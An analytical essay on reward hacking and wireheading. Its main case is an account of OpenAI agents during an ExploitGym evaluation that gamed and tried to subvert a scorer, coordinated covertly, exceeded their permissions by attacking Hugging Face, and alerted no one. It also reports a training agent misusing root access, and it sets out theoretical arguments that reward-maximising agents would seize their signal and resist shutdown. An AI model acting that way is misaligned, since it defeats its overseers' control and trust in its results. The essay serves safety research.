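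The model very rarely tampered with its reward code, and the researchers had arranged the stages to lead towards tampering. The result was still important in 2024 because no one had trained the model to edit reward code, so it must have generalised from milder forms of gaming. This tampering is a step further from wireheading than self-grading is, because the code was a mock-up and changing it did not change what the model learned.

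### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents tried to defeat a scorer that they had not been asked to attack. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant the agents to work in isolation.

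Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

The agents could discuss their tasks because some of them had found a way to leave messages for others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to its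 records for six days and could redact non-public information from their report.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. This was reward hacking in the narrow sense, since it did not tamper with the scorer. It would have worked, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which says that a solution must also use the specified weakness, and they concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail them.

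Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They tried to make the flag look properly earned, to get the programs they were supposed to break into replaced with easier ones, and to interfere with the grading. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own result but could help the others learn how the scorer worked. One agent agreed to end its run early for this purpose, even though it had a very large budget left, after reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero.

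The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were trying to find records of earlier runs that would show how the scoring was done. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The main goal was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

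OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, since a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. The figures are also rough, because AI assistants sorted the motives and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the results carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of their analysis, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

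The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back from particular actions, but none alerted a human.

These efforts did not improve the agents' scores. Many of the agents stopped running on July 12, probably before they could submit anything. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and the entries all seemed to be small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. If both findings are right, the agents altered some records but not the ones that would have affected their grades.

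### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI also reviewed the training of the models involved and wrote in its technical report that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Most of the cheating was simpler, such as finding answers on public websites.

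During one of its training runs, the research model also increasingly explored parts of the computer system that it had no permission to use, especially when the tools it expected were missing or broken. It became more likely to share data with other agents through improvised channels, too. OpenAI thinks the data sharing began with legitimate training, in which agents earned reward by working together through an official tool.

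This is consistent with training making rewarded shortcuts more common, and it makes the incident look less like a sudden change in the models' behaviour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI does not report how the same model would have behaved if training had never rewarded these shortcuts. Its reviewers also searched for this behaviour after the incident, when they knew what to look for.

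Circumstances also made a large difference. The longer OpenAI let agents work on a task, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. When OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and software from its coding product, Codex, in early experiments after the incident, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. So training had not made the models attack other systems regardless of their instructions.

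### Tampering with an imagined score

The agents plainly aimed to interfere with how their work was scored, but this wasn't wireheading in the strict sense. Wireheading requires a reward signal, and ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the scores went to OpenAI's researchers and no training program used them to update the models. If the agents had taken complete control of the scorer and passed every task, they would have changed their test results but not their reward.

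The incident also falls short of successful tampering. The agents tried to alter the scoring process, but the part that most concerned them existed only in the published version of the test. *Alignment and Reward Hacking (OpenAI/HuggingFace)* (2026), from the newsletter EHO Musings, describes them as "reward hacking an imagined reward function".

A false belief can evidently create an incentive to tamper as easily as a true one. In OpenAI's setup, the record of an agent's work had no effect on its score, but the agents acted as if that record were the main obstacle to passing. A developer therefore can't prevent attempts at tampering just by making tampering useless, because the agents also have to know that it is useless. Telling these agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack, but they could then have submitted their unearned flags and passed.

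The incident could still reasonably be called wireheading. Under Africa and Ting's broader definition, an agent that tries to take over its scorer is trying to wirehead, whether or not the score is used to train it. They also point out that a score can matter to a model indirectly, for example by affecting whether its developers deploy it.

A second argument is based on what the agents were disposed to do. During training, these models were rewarded for high scores, and they may not be able to tell whether a particular task is part of training or a test. The same agents might well have attacked the scorer if it had delivered real rewards. Olds and Milner's rats still pressed the lever occasionally after the current was off, and it seems natural to say that they were still trying to stimulate themselves. On this view, the missing connection to training was just a detail of the test, and we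 can infer little about the agents from it.

This second argument is stronger, but it supports only the claim that the agents might wirehead if they had the chance. Like a rat pressing a disconnected lever, they received no reward from what they did. They may not have been pursuing reward at all, since an agent aiming only to pass its test could have behaved the same way.

Keeping the narrower word also matters in practice, because describing the ExploitGym incident as wireheading would point developers towards a remedy that couldn't have prevented it. The usual remedy for wireheading is to put the reward signal beyond the model's control, which worked fairly well in Africa and Ting's experiment. In the ExploitGym runs, the agents had no training reward to control, and they attacked the scorer anyway.

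## Would a capable AI seek its own reward?

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents doesn't show whether they wanted reward or only wanted to pass the task they were given. The difference would matter a good deal in a more capable system, because an agent that only wants to pass its task has no reason to take over its own reward signal.

The argument that a capable AI would do so is older than language models. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI whose final goal is to maximise its future reward signal, and which therefore seizes control of that signal. As a prediction about systems that people train, the argument needs four claims:

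1. Training selects for high reward.
2. A capable system comes to represent what produces its reward.
3. It then acts for the sake of reward itself.
4. Controlling the signal is the surest way to get reward.

Most of the dispute is about whether a system that understands its reward would also want it.

### What training selects for

Reinforcement learning favours policies that earn high reward, but Turner's objection applies here because a robot that cares about trash and one that cares about points get the same updates as long as they behave alike.

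A model that does what its developers want and a model that seeks reward can behave differently when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a coding model trains on 100 kinds of task, and the grader rewards what the developers wanted on 95 of them. On the other five it rewards something else, such as passing a faulty test. A model that does what the developers want earns reward on 95 kinds of task, while a model that works out what the grader rewards earns it on all 100. Each grading error therefore pushes training a little towards the second kind of model.

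Fixing the five faulty graders would remove that push but not reverse it, because both models would then score 100. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that this remedy has the same limitation, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader does well on those cases too.

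The example compares reward-seeking only with doing what the developers want, but a model with 95 good habits and five bad ones would also score 100, without having any idea of a grader. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions a habit of this sort that doesn't seem to be a plan for getting reward. On about 5% of unrelated queries, GPT-5.1 silently called a calculator and added 1 + 1, apparently because training had somehow reinforced calculator use.

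Habits become less practical as tasks become more varied, because each habit has to be reinforced separately. A model that tries to predict what the grader will check can use the same strategy on a task it has never seen. This seems to me the best reason to expect more reward-seeking as training increases, but the argument depends on which strategy is easier to learn in training.

### Knowing where reward comes from

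Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from reward can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the problem using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

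However much ordinary experience the agent has, two hypotheses fit its data equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent could test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, the hypothesis about the box is ruled out. The designers can't change the agent's conclusion by sending a low reward, because that reward would also reach the agent as a number through the camera.

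Cohen and colleagues rest their conclusion on six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no strong initial leaning towards the hypothesis that the designers had in mind.
4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart costs little.
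5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about learning give the agent a reason to control the camera, and those about achievement and winning imply that it could do so even if humans resisted. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about achievement fails for an AI that can take only a few simple actions, though internet access could change that. The conclusion can also be fairly doubtful even if all six assumptions are plausible. If each held with probability 0.85, independently of the others, all six would hold with probability 0.38.

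The assumption about initial leanings looks weakest for language models. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge has little reason to prefer the box to the camera. A language model has read a great deal about what people want before it earns its first reward, so it may strongly favour the hypothesis that the user wants working code. But it has also read about graders and reward hacking, so the rival hypothesis is familiar too.

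Language models also differ from Cohen's agent in that they don't normally observe their reward, so they have to infer that a grader exists and what it checks.

Leading models evidently infer this at least some of the time. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation apparently helped it earn reward.

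### From knowing about reward to wanting it

Turner's trash-collecting robot may have no tendency to press its own reward button, partly because training strengthens only the actions an agent takes. If the cleaning robot writes to its register once in a billion shifts and trains for a million shifts, the chance that it ever receives the million points is about 0.1%. However large the reward is, it doesn't affect training unless the robot receives it.

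An agent with some foresight might also deliberately avoid the button. If it cares about trash and can predict that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead, it has a reason not to press it.

This protection depends on how the agent explores. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time through an interface that couldn't set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had root privileges (full control of the machine), and used them to change the time. The agent then received a reward in training. It didn't touch its own reward, but an agent that searches like this is much more likely to find a register than one that tries actions at random.

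Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies designs modelled on the brain, has a different reply to Turner, about agents that plan with learned values and keep learning. Such an agent predicts the results of a plan and rates them with a value function learned from past rewards. When a reward is larger than expected, the learning process raises the value of whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived.

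Suppose the trainers sometimes press the robot's button by mistake when there is no trash in the can, and sometimes forget to press it when there is. The button press then predicts reward perfectly, while trash in the can predicts it only roughly, so the robot tends to shift from valuing the trash to valuing the button press. Once it values the button being pressed, it can plan to press the button itself, even if it has never done so before and training has therefore never reinforced the act.

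Byrnes's reply seems right for agents of that design, provided they have a clear concept of the button and the button predicts reward better than the task does. It applies less directly to most current language models, which don't rate their plans with a separate value function and whose parameters usually stop changing after release.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They couldn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may recognise a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

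Instead, they changed what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers describing a world where the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the measure was

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants loops.

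The opposing preference matters because, in early experiments that described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model could therefore follow the grader to please the user.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less.

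They then tested several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

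The choice of coding style harms nobody, but another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without the tool.

| Stage of o3 training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
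| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the gaps is therefore more informative than the individual rates, and it is large.

This is good evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, and it counts against reading Turner as saying that this hardly ever happens. It is much weaker evidence about wireheading. A model that breaks a promise because the grader rewards finishing is still doing what the grader rewards, whereas a wireheading model would make the grader irrelevant. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It covers coding tasks and unfinished models, not the version of o3 that OpenAI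 released.

### Whether a reward-seeker would take the signal

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could. It imagines a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program this box to replace what it observes with anything it likes. The paper considers four agents, all based on AIXI, that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

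| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | High reward | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, as soon as possible | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

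The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, since it pays 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

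P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches to the box once it is 67% sure the box works, and one that expects 0.9 switches at 91%. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs, but the reasoning is hard to fault for the reinforcement-learning agent. An agent that really does maximise its future reward signal will control that signal if it can do so easily.

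Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a rational agent would reject this kind of counterfeit reward, because it judges possible futures by its present goals. A robot that wants a clean floor would reject a future with a dirty floor and a million points in its reward register, because the floor would still be dirty.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern agents with different kinds of goals. Even Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal about its observations, which a convincing illusion would fully satisfy, whereas Omohundro's agent has a goal about the world. Controlling the signal is the best plan only for an agent whose goal is the signal, so the fourth claim is nearly trivial if the third is true and false otherwise.

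Designers can build Omohundro's idea into an agent. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe "current-RF optimization", in which the agent evaluates every plan with the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent adds up R(Sₖ; Θₖ), the reward at each future time k according to the reward function in force at that time. A current-RF agent planning at time t adds up R(Sₖ; Θₜ), which applies the reward function in force at t to every future time.

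In the game with rocks and diamonds, suppose the current rule gives +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. An ordinary agent would change the rock's reward to +1 and deliver one of each for a total of 2. The current-RF agent values that plan under the current rule, at 1 − 1 = 0, so it prefers to deliver the diamond alone for 1.

A drawback of this design is that an agent whose current rule is wrong may resist correction, because the correction looks like a loss when judged by that rule. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe a version that plans as if its rule will never change, so it has no incentive to alter the rule or protect it.

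The method also doesn't stop an agent from covering its camera, because the rule stays the same. Preventing that requires a goal that refers to the agent's model of the world, not to its raw observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends such goals against the objection that the model might be wrong, arguing that an agent with a bad enough model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person does who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

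These designs show that intelligence doesn't by itself lead to wireheading. They are less reassuring about language models, because nobody writes a language model's goal or chooses whether that goal refers to the world or to a score.

### Reading the 2026 incident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks the agents relied on both habits and planning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that training had apparently reinforced some parts of the plan, such as using shared storage as a message board, but couldn't have reinforced the whole plan, because the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. Cotra compared this to people, who have instincts from evolution but also a general ability to plan, which they can use to pursue goals such as becoming a senator.

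Patel asked why the agents cared about an evaluation that couldn't change them. Cotra replied that a model which tried hard only when it thought it was in training would be useless, and its developers would keep starting over until they had one that tried hard everywhere. This explanation is plausible and counts somewhat against strict reward-seeking. An agent that wanted only its training reward, and knew it was in a test, would have had no reason to bother with ExploitGym.

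Alexander also reads the incident as the pursuit of success at tasks. In this account, training makes an AI "want" to succeed at the task in front of it, repeat actions that worked before and gain generally useful abilities. Cotra also noticed the agents trying to gain such abilities. They worked hard to get better internet access, often on the grounds that it might help the group somehow.

OpenAI interprets the incident more modestly, as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" where impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. It also found little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Küsters argues in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the risk comes from the freedom to act that OpenAI gave the model, not from the model itself.

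The agents' freedom to act explains how far they got, but not why they targeted a scorer. The point about coincidence is stronger. Alexander similarly concedes in a later Astral Codex Ten essay that misbehaviour learned in this kind of training doesn't seem to spread readily to different settings. That makes the incident weaker evidence about what the same models would do elsewhere.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander compares people who take comfort from the limited harm to a patient who learns he has cancer and relaxes because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison seems fair, but it concerns how dangerous such motives could become, not what the motives were.

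### Satisfied or dangerous

An AI that gave itself maximum reward might seem to have disabled itself. Aslanides's maze agent did nothing useful after it reached the special tile. A system with nothing more to gain would have no reason for conflict with anyone, and its owners would presumably notice that it had stopped working and switch it off.

But being switched off would end the reward. Ring and Orseau put the agent's own code inside the environment, where other things can change it. A reinforcement-learning agent that has set its reward to 1 can then lose reward only by losing its code. In a simplified case, they argue that this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The case allows just two programs, the agent's own and a "simpleton" that always gets zero, and the agent can fake its reward while still seeing the rest of the world. Ring and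 Orseau note that, unlike a human drug user, the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

How much the agent gains from protecting itself depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as its signal stays intact.

| Chance that the signal survives each step | Expected reward over the next 10 steps | Expected reward with no time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
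| 99% | 9.5 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 999 |

Extra safety raises expected reward by about 5% for an agent that looks ten steps ahead, but tenfold for an agent with no time limit. Bostrom argues more generally that an AI with full control of its reward could still use more resources to make the signal last longer or an interruption less likely. Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%.

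A wish to protect the signal isn't enough to support that conclusion, because fighting humanity is itself risky. If an attack had a 30% chance of getting the agent destroyed and staying hidden had only a 1% chance, the agent would do better to hide. Ring and Orseau also show that in some environments a survival agent stops exploring once it has learned that a certain action gets its code deleted. A cautious wireheader might therefore leave people alone for a long time, but it would have no reason to keep doing so if it became strong enough to win safely.

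A wireheading AI is probably harmless if it tampers with its reward signal out of habit, because it is repeating a reinforced action rather than following a plan. It is also fairly harmless if it looks only a few steps ahead. But an AI that would seek out its reward signal without ever having tampered with it before is likely to be a good long-range planner, and such planners have the most to gain from defending the signal afterwards.

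### How likely is each?

Some form of reward hacking is close to certain in any system trained hard on an imperfect measure, whether it is a simple game-playing agent or a language model. How often it happens is much less certain. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its researchers couldn't produce high rates in any training run they could feasibly study, and that many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed. By contrast, Çağatan and Zhao found language models reward hacking in simple games the models had never trained on. More capable models will probably find more loopholes, but they may also need them less often.

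The systems likely to tamper with their scores are agents that have tools, run for a long time, can access the system that grades them, and face tasks they can't pass honestly. Language models have already tried this under those conditions. Tampering appears to be uncommon on ordinary tasks with working tools, and a wish to pass the test is enough to explain the attempts. More capable agents will be able to access more of the grading system, so without better isolation a larger share of attempts will probably succeed, even if agents don't try more often.

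Strict wireheading is unlikely in today's language models as developers normally train and use them. These models cannot reach the reward signal, most stop learning before anyone uses them, and the evidence about their motives suggests that they mainly aim to satisfy graders or complete tasks. Wireheading is likely, and in some designs almost guaranteed, when the designers let a system set its own reward or build a planner whose explicit goal is the reward signal. It is harder to predict in a future agent that plans far ahead, keeps learning from reward while it works and can reach the computers that deliver the reward. Byrnes's mechanism gives a good reason to expect some such agents to come to value the signal, but nobody has tested it on a system capable enough to settle the question.

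## Can a market economy exploit a measure?

A market economy arguably cannot reward hack, because it has no measure to exploit. Reward hacking needs an optimiser, a measure that someone has given it, and an intention that the measure stands for. The cleaning robot's owners, for example, gave it a dust count because they wanted a clean floor. The people in a market economy have aims and the firms have accounts, but no one combines these into a single score and sets the economy as a whole to raise it.

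The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must be in the premises. The economist James Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, defended something close to the premise about the measure. He held that a market's order does not exist apart from the trading that produces it. In his view, people don't know what they will choose until they face the choice, so even an all-knowing designer couldn't work out the right result beforehand and compare the market's result with it.

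This claim is doubtful, since a diabetic knows before entering a pharmacy that she wants insulin. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody has given the economy a measure to maximise, which could be true even if there are good standards for judging how well the economy does.

### Prices and losses

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek explained how an economy can adapt to events that hardly anyone in it knows about. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so firms use less of it or switch to something else. They don't need to know about the mine. Each firm knows which of its own products could do without tin, and it can judge from the price roughly how badly others want the metal.

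*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay otherwise critical of markets, describes what can happen without such prices. Soviet planners could guess that a household needed one refrigerator, but they had no good way to estimate how many windscreen wipers would break in a year. An American professor who visited in 1989 reported that Soviet cars had no wipers, because thieves took them and replacements were hard to find. A powerful computer might not have solved the problem. Tupy and Boettke, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), argue that a planner can't just collect the right prices, because prices form only when people bid against each other for scarce things.

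Prices would have little effect if firms could ignore them forever. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that losses remove firms that ignore prices, whatever their owners were trying to achieve. One bakery may set its prices by careful calculation and another by copying the shop next door. Either will eventually close unless it covers its costs, so the surviving bakeries tend to look as if someone had planned them for profit.

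This is a kind of search, so the economy is arguably an optimiser, though a slow one. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which gives one bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions. Firms also can't copy themselves the way bacteria do, so copies of the best-run company of 50 years ago have not taken over the economy.

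In discussing reward hacking, Gwern argues that staff can game the internal measures a firm uses to judge its departments, such as the number of daily users. But the firm as a whole must eventually make a profit or go bankrupt, and Gwern calls this outer test "uncheatable". That seems too strong, because the test shows at best whether a firm can pay its bills, and a factory can do that for a century while poisoning a river.

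### Whether a market maximises welfare

Economists often say that markets maximise welfare, and if so, welfare might be the missing measure. The claim usually rests on the first welfare theorem, whose conditions Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Markets must be complete, which means people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and effects on third parties. They must also be perfectly competitive, with no transaction costs, no private information and nobody powerful enough to influence prices. Under these conditions, voluntary trade leads to a Pareto-efficient result, in which no one can become better off without making someone else worse off.

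No real economy meets these conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give caring for one's own children as an example of something people can't fully trade. But the theorem wouldn't provide a measure even in an ideal economy, because Pareto efficiency doesn't rank most outcomes against each other. For example, an economy in which one person owns everything is Pareto-efficient if she would rather keep it all.

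In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved the more specific result that, under similar conditions, the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility (a number for how well off a person is). As *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains, each person's weight is inversely proportional to the utility she would gain from a little more consumption. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so rich people get larger weights. This weighted sum looks like a measure that an economy might be maximising.

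Suppose two traders, Ann and Ben, have 4 apples and 4 nuts between them, which they can divide into pieces. Both have the same tastes:

u = ln(apples) + ln(nuts).

People with these tastes spend half their wealth on apples and half on nuts. If Ann starts with all the apples and Ben with all the nuts, one apple trades for one nut, so the two people are equally rich. Each ends up with 2 apples and 2 nuts. This division also maximises u(Ann) + u(Ben).

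Now suppose Ann starts with 3 of each and Ben with 1 of each. Neither can gain from trading, so they keep what they have. This outcome maximises 3 × u(Ann) + u(Ben), but not the equally weighted sum. With the 3-to-1 weights, a small extra piece of apple adds value at a rate of 3 × 1/3 = 1 if Ann gets it and 1 × 1/1 = 1 if Ben does, so moving apple between them can't raise the total. The same is true of nuts.

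| Final holdings | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 3 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann and Ben have 2 of each | 2.77 | 5.55 |
| Ann has 3 of each, Ben has 1 of each | 2.20 | 6.59 |

In each case, the market maximises a different weighted sum. Nobody set Ann's weight at three times Ben's. An economist infers that ratio from the outcome, or predicts the outcome from the traders' property and tastes. In a worked case with similar tastes, *The Economy's Potential* (2022) finds that each person's weight is her income. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* calls this principle "one dollar one vote".

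The weights can change even when nobody's property does. Suppose Ann starts with 3 apples and 1 nut, and Ben with 1 apple and 3 nuts. One apple trades for one nut, so they are equally rich and their weights are equal. Then both come to like apples more, and their utility becomes 3 ln(apples) + ln(nuts). An apple now trades for 3 nuts, which makes Ann's goods worth 10 nuts and Ben's worth 6. They trade until Ann has 2.5 of each good and Ben has 1.5. This outcome maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, in which Ann's weight is now 5 to Ben's 3 only because she started with more apples.

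The robot's dust count, by contrast, was a measure that stayed the same whatever the robot did. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking likewise compares policies under two fixed reward functions. If the weights always adjust so that the actual outcome scores highest, no one can point to a better-scoring outcome that the market should have reached, or to a trick that raised its score.

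Another result in *The Economy's Potential* provides the best case for treating the market as an optimiser of welfare. In equilibrium, the price of a good equals the amount by which one more unit would raise the weighted sum. Traders who respond to prices are therefore a little like a training program that follows the slope of its reward. But the slope depends on the weights, which depend on incomes, which depend on the prices the traders themselves produce.

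A computer program can also use Negishi's weights. Nordhaus and Yang used them in a 1996 model of climate policy, adjusting the weights in each period so that the model would not recommend transfers between rich and poor regions. A program that searches for the policy with the highest weighted sum does have a given measure, and it could exploit an error in that measure, for instance by recommending too much coal use because the model left out flood damage.

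### Profit as the measure

A critic can accept all this and reply that profit is the measure and welfare is the intention behind it. Braganza (2022) argues along these lines in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. People justify markets by the well-being they bring, and profit stands in for well-being much as test scores stand in for education. On this view, a factory that profits by poisoning a river resembles the boat that scored by going in circles. Braganza adds that refusing to name a goal for markets is risky, because nobody can notice a measure failing without some idea of what it was for.

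In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that companies would at first deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, but that eventually delivering value by that measure would mostly mean manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Slides from a talk by CHAI (2025), an AI research centre at Berkeley, quote this prediction.

One reply is that each firm tries to maximise its own profit, but the economy as a whole does not maximise total profit. Suppose a product costs 20 to make, and buyers take 100 − P units at a price of P. A single seller does best by charging 60, which sells 40 units for a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600. If other firms can enter in pursuit of that profit, they undercut each other until the price is close to 20 and total profit is close to zero. The buyers' gain rises from 800 to nearly 3,200. An optimiser that was maximising the whole economy's profit would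 have kept the new firms out.

This answers the claim that the economy maximises profit, but it doesn't fully answer Braganza. Reinforcement learning also scores attempts one at a time, and training can still exploit a faulty test even if no one scores the training process as a whole. Competition could similarly exploit profit if firms that earn it through a harmful practice grow while the others close. The main difference is that a developer chose the test to get working code, whereas no one chose profit as the economy's measure. This difference is smaller when a government sets up a market for a particular purpose, as with tradable pollution permits.

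Pollution itself is not a very good example of reward hacking. Suppose a dye factory sells a batch for 100, spends 80 making it and does 30 worth of damage to a fishery downstream. The firm earns 20, but if customers value the dye at exactly what they pay, people as a whole are 10 worse off. The damage is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the trade. It has no price, so it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

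Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, citing earlier work on how AI systems go wrong, list negative side effects separately from reward hacking. Pollution from the dye works seems to be a side effect, because the customers got the dye they wanted, whereas nobody wanted a boat that went in circles. The dye works is more like a cleaning robot that picks up the dust properly but knocks over a vase.

Still, the remedy for pollution looks a lot like correcting a reward function. A tax of 30 on each batch turns the dye works' profit of 20 into a loss of 10, so the firm has to stop or find a cleaner process. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe such taxes as a way to realign the market's proxies with society's goal. To set the tax, the government first has to estimate the damage, much as a developer has to know what the reward function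 left out before correcting it.

Good intentions may not be enough without a tax. Braganza simulated agents who care about a shared goal but compete on a proxy for it. Caring about the goal kept them from abandoning it altogether, but competition could still leave them unable to pursue it properly. Braganza calls this "lock-in". For example, the owner of the dye works might be glad to pay for a filter if her rivals had to pay for one too.

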